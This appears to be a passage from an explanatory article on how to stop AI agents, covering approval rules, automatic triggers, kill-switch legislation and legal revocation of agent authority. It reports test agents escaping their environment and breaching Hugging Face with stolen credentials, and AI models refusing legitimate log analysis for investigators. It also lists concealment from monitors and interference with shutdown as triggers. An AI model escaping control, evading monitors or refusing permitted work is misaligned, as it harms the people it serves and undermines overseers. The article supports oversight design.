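OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The claim is therefore weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch behaviour nobody has seen before.

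Hugging Face also changed its alerts after the intrusion, which had run over a weekend. A serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day. Its investigators also lost time when commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs, because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. They switched to a model running on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An operator who expects to use AI to understand an incident should test beforehand whether the model will analyse attack logs.

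### Who should be able to press the switch

Letting anyone press a stop button doesn't guarantee that someone will. *The Law of Stop* describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. Stopping an escalator without cause can also injure the people on it.

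Someone might stop an agent needlessly on purpose. A competitor, for example, could harm the shop just by halting its mailing on the morning of a sale. Requiring several people to approve a stop makes this harder but also delays stops that are needed. The table compares three approval rules for a team of three people, using invented numbers. It assumes that each person answers within ten minutes 80% of the time and has a 1% chance per year of having their login stolen, and that these events are independent.

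| Approvals needed | Chance of a genuine order within ten minutes | Yearly chance that thieves could give a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Every rule that needs more than one person would do worse in practice than these figures show, because all three people may be asleep at 3 a.m. and one fraudulent email may fool them all.

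Who may order a stop should depend on how much it would disrupt. Pausing the mail agent delays some marketing, so anyone on duty should be able to do it alone. Stopping every agent in the shop's account also halts refunds, so that order could require two people. If the second person doesn't answer within a few minutes, the first should still be able to pause the agents one at a time. The shop should review each stop the next day without punishing honest mistakes, since an engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will hesitate longer.

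The gateways and outside companies must be able to tell a genuine order from a forged one. The shop can give each authorised person a small hardware device that signs orders. Each order would name the agent, the scope of the stop, the agent's new minimum number, the time and the person responsible. Each gateway checks the signature against a public key that it already holds, so the order works even when the company's login service is down. The device should be able to sign only stop orders, so that a thief could interrupt the mailing but couldn't restart a killed agent.

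The shop needs a different arrangement with outside companies. An email provider's night staff would be right to refuse a stranger who phones and asks them to cut off a customer's mail, so the shop should register with the provider the names of the people who may make that request and a number for calling them back. A company receiving harmful traffic from the agent should also be able to reach someone at the shop who can stop it.

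### Automatic and human triggers

A program can order a stop in milliseconds, but it may stop a healthy agent. Whether to let it act without waiting for a person depends on how often its alarms are right and what each mistake costs. An automatic stop does less expected harm than waiting if

p × h × d > (1 − p) × c

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, *h* is the harm the agent does each minute, *d* is how many minutes a person would take to order the stop, and *c* is the harm a needless stop would do.

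Suppose only one in ten alarms about the mail agent is right and an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond. At 300 emails a minute, waiting for the engineer allows an average of 0.1 × 300 × 15 = 450 harmful emails per alarm. An automatic stop pauses the agent needlessly in nine alarms out of ten, so it is better than waiting if a needless pause does less damage than 450 / 0.9 = 500 harmful emails. That is almost certainly true for marketing mail, but it may not be for password resets, because a pause locks customers out of their accounts.

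The calculation assumes that the engineer would eventually make the right decision, which is optimistic given the advice of 27 June. It also assumes that nobody would trigger an automatic stop on purpose. If 20 complaints in a minute were enough to trigger one, anyone could halt the mailing by sending 20 complaints. A program also catches only what its designers thought to measure, such as a high sending rate, so it might miss an agent that sent one disastrous email.

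The shop can let programs order narrow stops that are easy to reverse, and leave wide stops to people. If an alarm pauses the mail agent, an engineer has time to decide whether to kill it or let it resume. This resembles OpenAI's plan to end a test when nobody answers, except that the agent stays paused while the engineer decides.

### What the rules demand

A law about stopping AI can require a capability to stop the system, an actual stop in certain circumstances, or evidence that the system has stopped. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, surveys 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

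Perez argues that a rule about stopping has to settle what can technically be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The table applies the simpler test of capability, action and evidence to the most specific provisions.

| Provision | Capability | Action | Evidence of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A high-risk system must have a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | None | None |
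| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | None | A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | Large AI companies must be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut systems down | The government may order any of these steps after a serious incident | The company must confirm that it has obeyed, and the government must verify this |

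The European rules cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, so they probably wouldn't cover a marketing agent. Perez notes that the rules don't specify who may order a suspension or under what conditions the system may resume. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including Article 14. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company has to check which date now applies to its system.

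Two members of the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026; H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published on his website in August, Lieu cited continuing hacks by AI agents as a reason for urgency. Feldgoise and colleagues still described requirements like the bill's as proposals on 12 November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

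The bill would apply to companies that offer a system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. The shop would not be covered, but its model provider might be. The government could order a stop after a "covered incident", which includes:

- interference by the system with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
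- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, since the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult two other officials and determine that an incident has occurred before using that power.

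It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the July incident, because its definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that, for the bill's purposes, the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the text doesn't settle the point. The possible gap is awkward because lawmakers cite the incident as evidence that companies' voluntary commitments aren't enough, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

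Of the three provisions, only the bill requires evidence of a stop. The company must confirm that it carried out the order, and the Secretary must check through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. The company must also preserve the model's telemetry and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. But the bill doesn't define what counts as stopped. A model provider could show that its model no longer runs, and the mail agent's tokens, timer and finished emails could still be in place at the shop.

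Feldgoise and colleagues count Senate bill 5417 and a California executive order among the recent proposals to require kill switches. These proposals all call for a kill switch to exist, but only some would let officials order its use. Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced the California order on 18 September 2026 as a step to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". That goal comes before any duty to use a switch, and well before any duty to prove that it worked.

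Courts may set standards in the meantime. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could influence what companies do before the next incident, but a lawsuit is too slow to stop an agent during one.

Perez wants legislators to go further and create a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone can halt it. Perez also proposes an emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence that a stop depends on, backup channels, and ways to contain harm when a stop fails.

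To support this, Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for harms such as fraud and deepfakes was mostly legal authority, while for physical harm and for agents it was mostly the technical means. The finding about technical means partly undercuts the article's conclusion that stopping is fundamentally more a legal problem than an engineering one. Even with a new legal power to stop agents, the order would often have reached someone who couldn't carry it out. The 80% figure may also overstate how often systems go unstopped, because an early stop may prevent the harm that would have brought an incident to public notice.

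### The case against a government switch

The US government has already used another law, on export controls, to order a stop. Its June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer. The government cited a demonstrated way of getting past the models' safeguards, but it published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

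Anthropic later trained a filter that blocked the method, and full access returned on 1 July. The fix suggests the weakness was worth repairing, but not that every customer had to lose the service in the meantime. Because the evidence is secret, outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified, which is a good reason to distrust an open-ended power. An official who can switch off a widely used service without giving reasons could use the threat to punish a company or win concessions from it. Officials also usually know less than the company about what a shutdown will break. If the law requires every large provider to build a switch, attackers will try to forge the order that operates it.

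Leaving the decision to companies also has a risk, because a company loses money or research time when it stops its own system. OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June and let the test continue, and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

The House bill would address part of Anthropic's objection by putting the power in a statute, requiring a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and allowing a challenge in a federal appeals court. But an order would stay in force during an appeal. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer; no answer would count as a refusal. A company that received a mistaken order could therefore be shut down for a week before it got a first decision. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when service may resume. An order that expired after a few days unless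 the government showed a court its evidence would address more of the objection and still allow a fast stop.

Such a power would also do little about the delay that mattered most in July, the six days between the agents' last activity at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. Until that alert, no official could have known which company to order.

### Withdrawing an agent's authority in law

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper by the lawyer Natasha Blycha and colleagues, proposes a different kind of stop, withdrawing an agent's legal authority. The paper argues that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Under the proposal, a registry would link each agent to an identified person or company. Contracts and other legal instruments, written so that software can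 evaluate them, would govern each act as it happens. Revoking the agent's authority within this system would serve as a "legal kill switch".

If the shop withdraws the mail agent's authority in such a registry but doesn't revoke the agent's access token, the provider keeps accepting its emails, because the token is still valid and the provider never checks the registry. If the token has an hour left, the agent can send customers 18,000 emails without legal authority.

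The result changes if the provider or a gateway must check the registry before accepting each request. The registry then does the same job as the lookup for reference tokens, and it can fail in the same ways, through old copies, lost messages and outages. The gateway's refusal stops the email, whatever the legal reason for refusing. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of the proposal's limits, and testing it in practice as one of the open questions.

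A registry could still shorten the time it takes to reach the right person. If Hugging Face could have looked up the agents in its systems, it might have contacted OpenAI within hours. But those agents were using other people's credentials, so a lookup would have pointed to the wrong owners. The paper recommends that organisations admit only registered agents, which would help against an agent that identifies itself as an agent but not against one that logs in as a person.

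Despite legal revocation, the shop may still be bound by what the agent promises after noon. In many countries, someone who has dealt with a human agent can rely on that agent's apparent authority until they learn that it has ended. A court might extend the same protection to a customer who receives a discount code from the mail agent. The paper cites a 2024 Canadian decision in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The shop should therefore revoke the token first, then record the withdrawal and tell customers which offers it won't honour. The record would help settle who is liable for any email sent in between.
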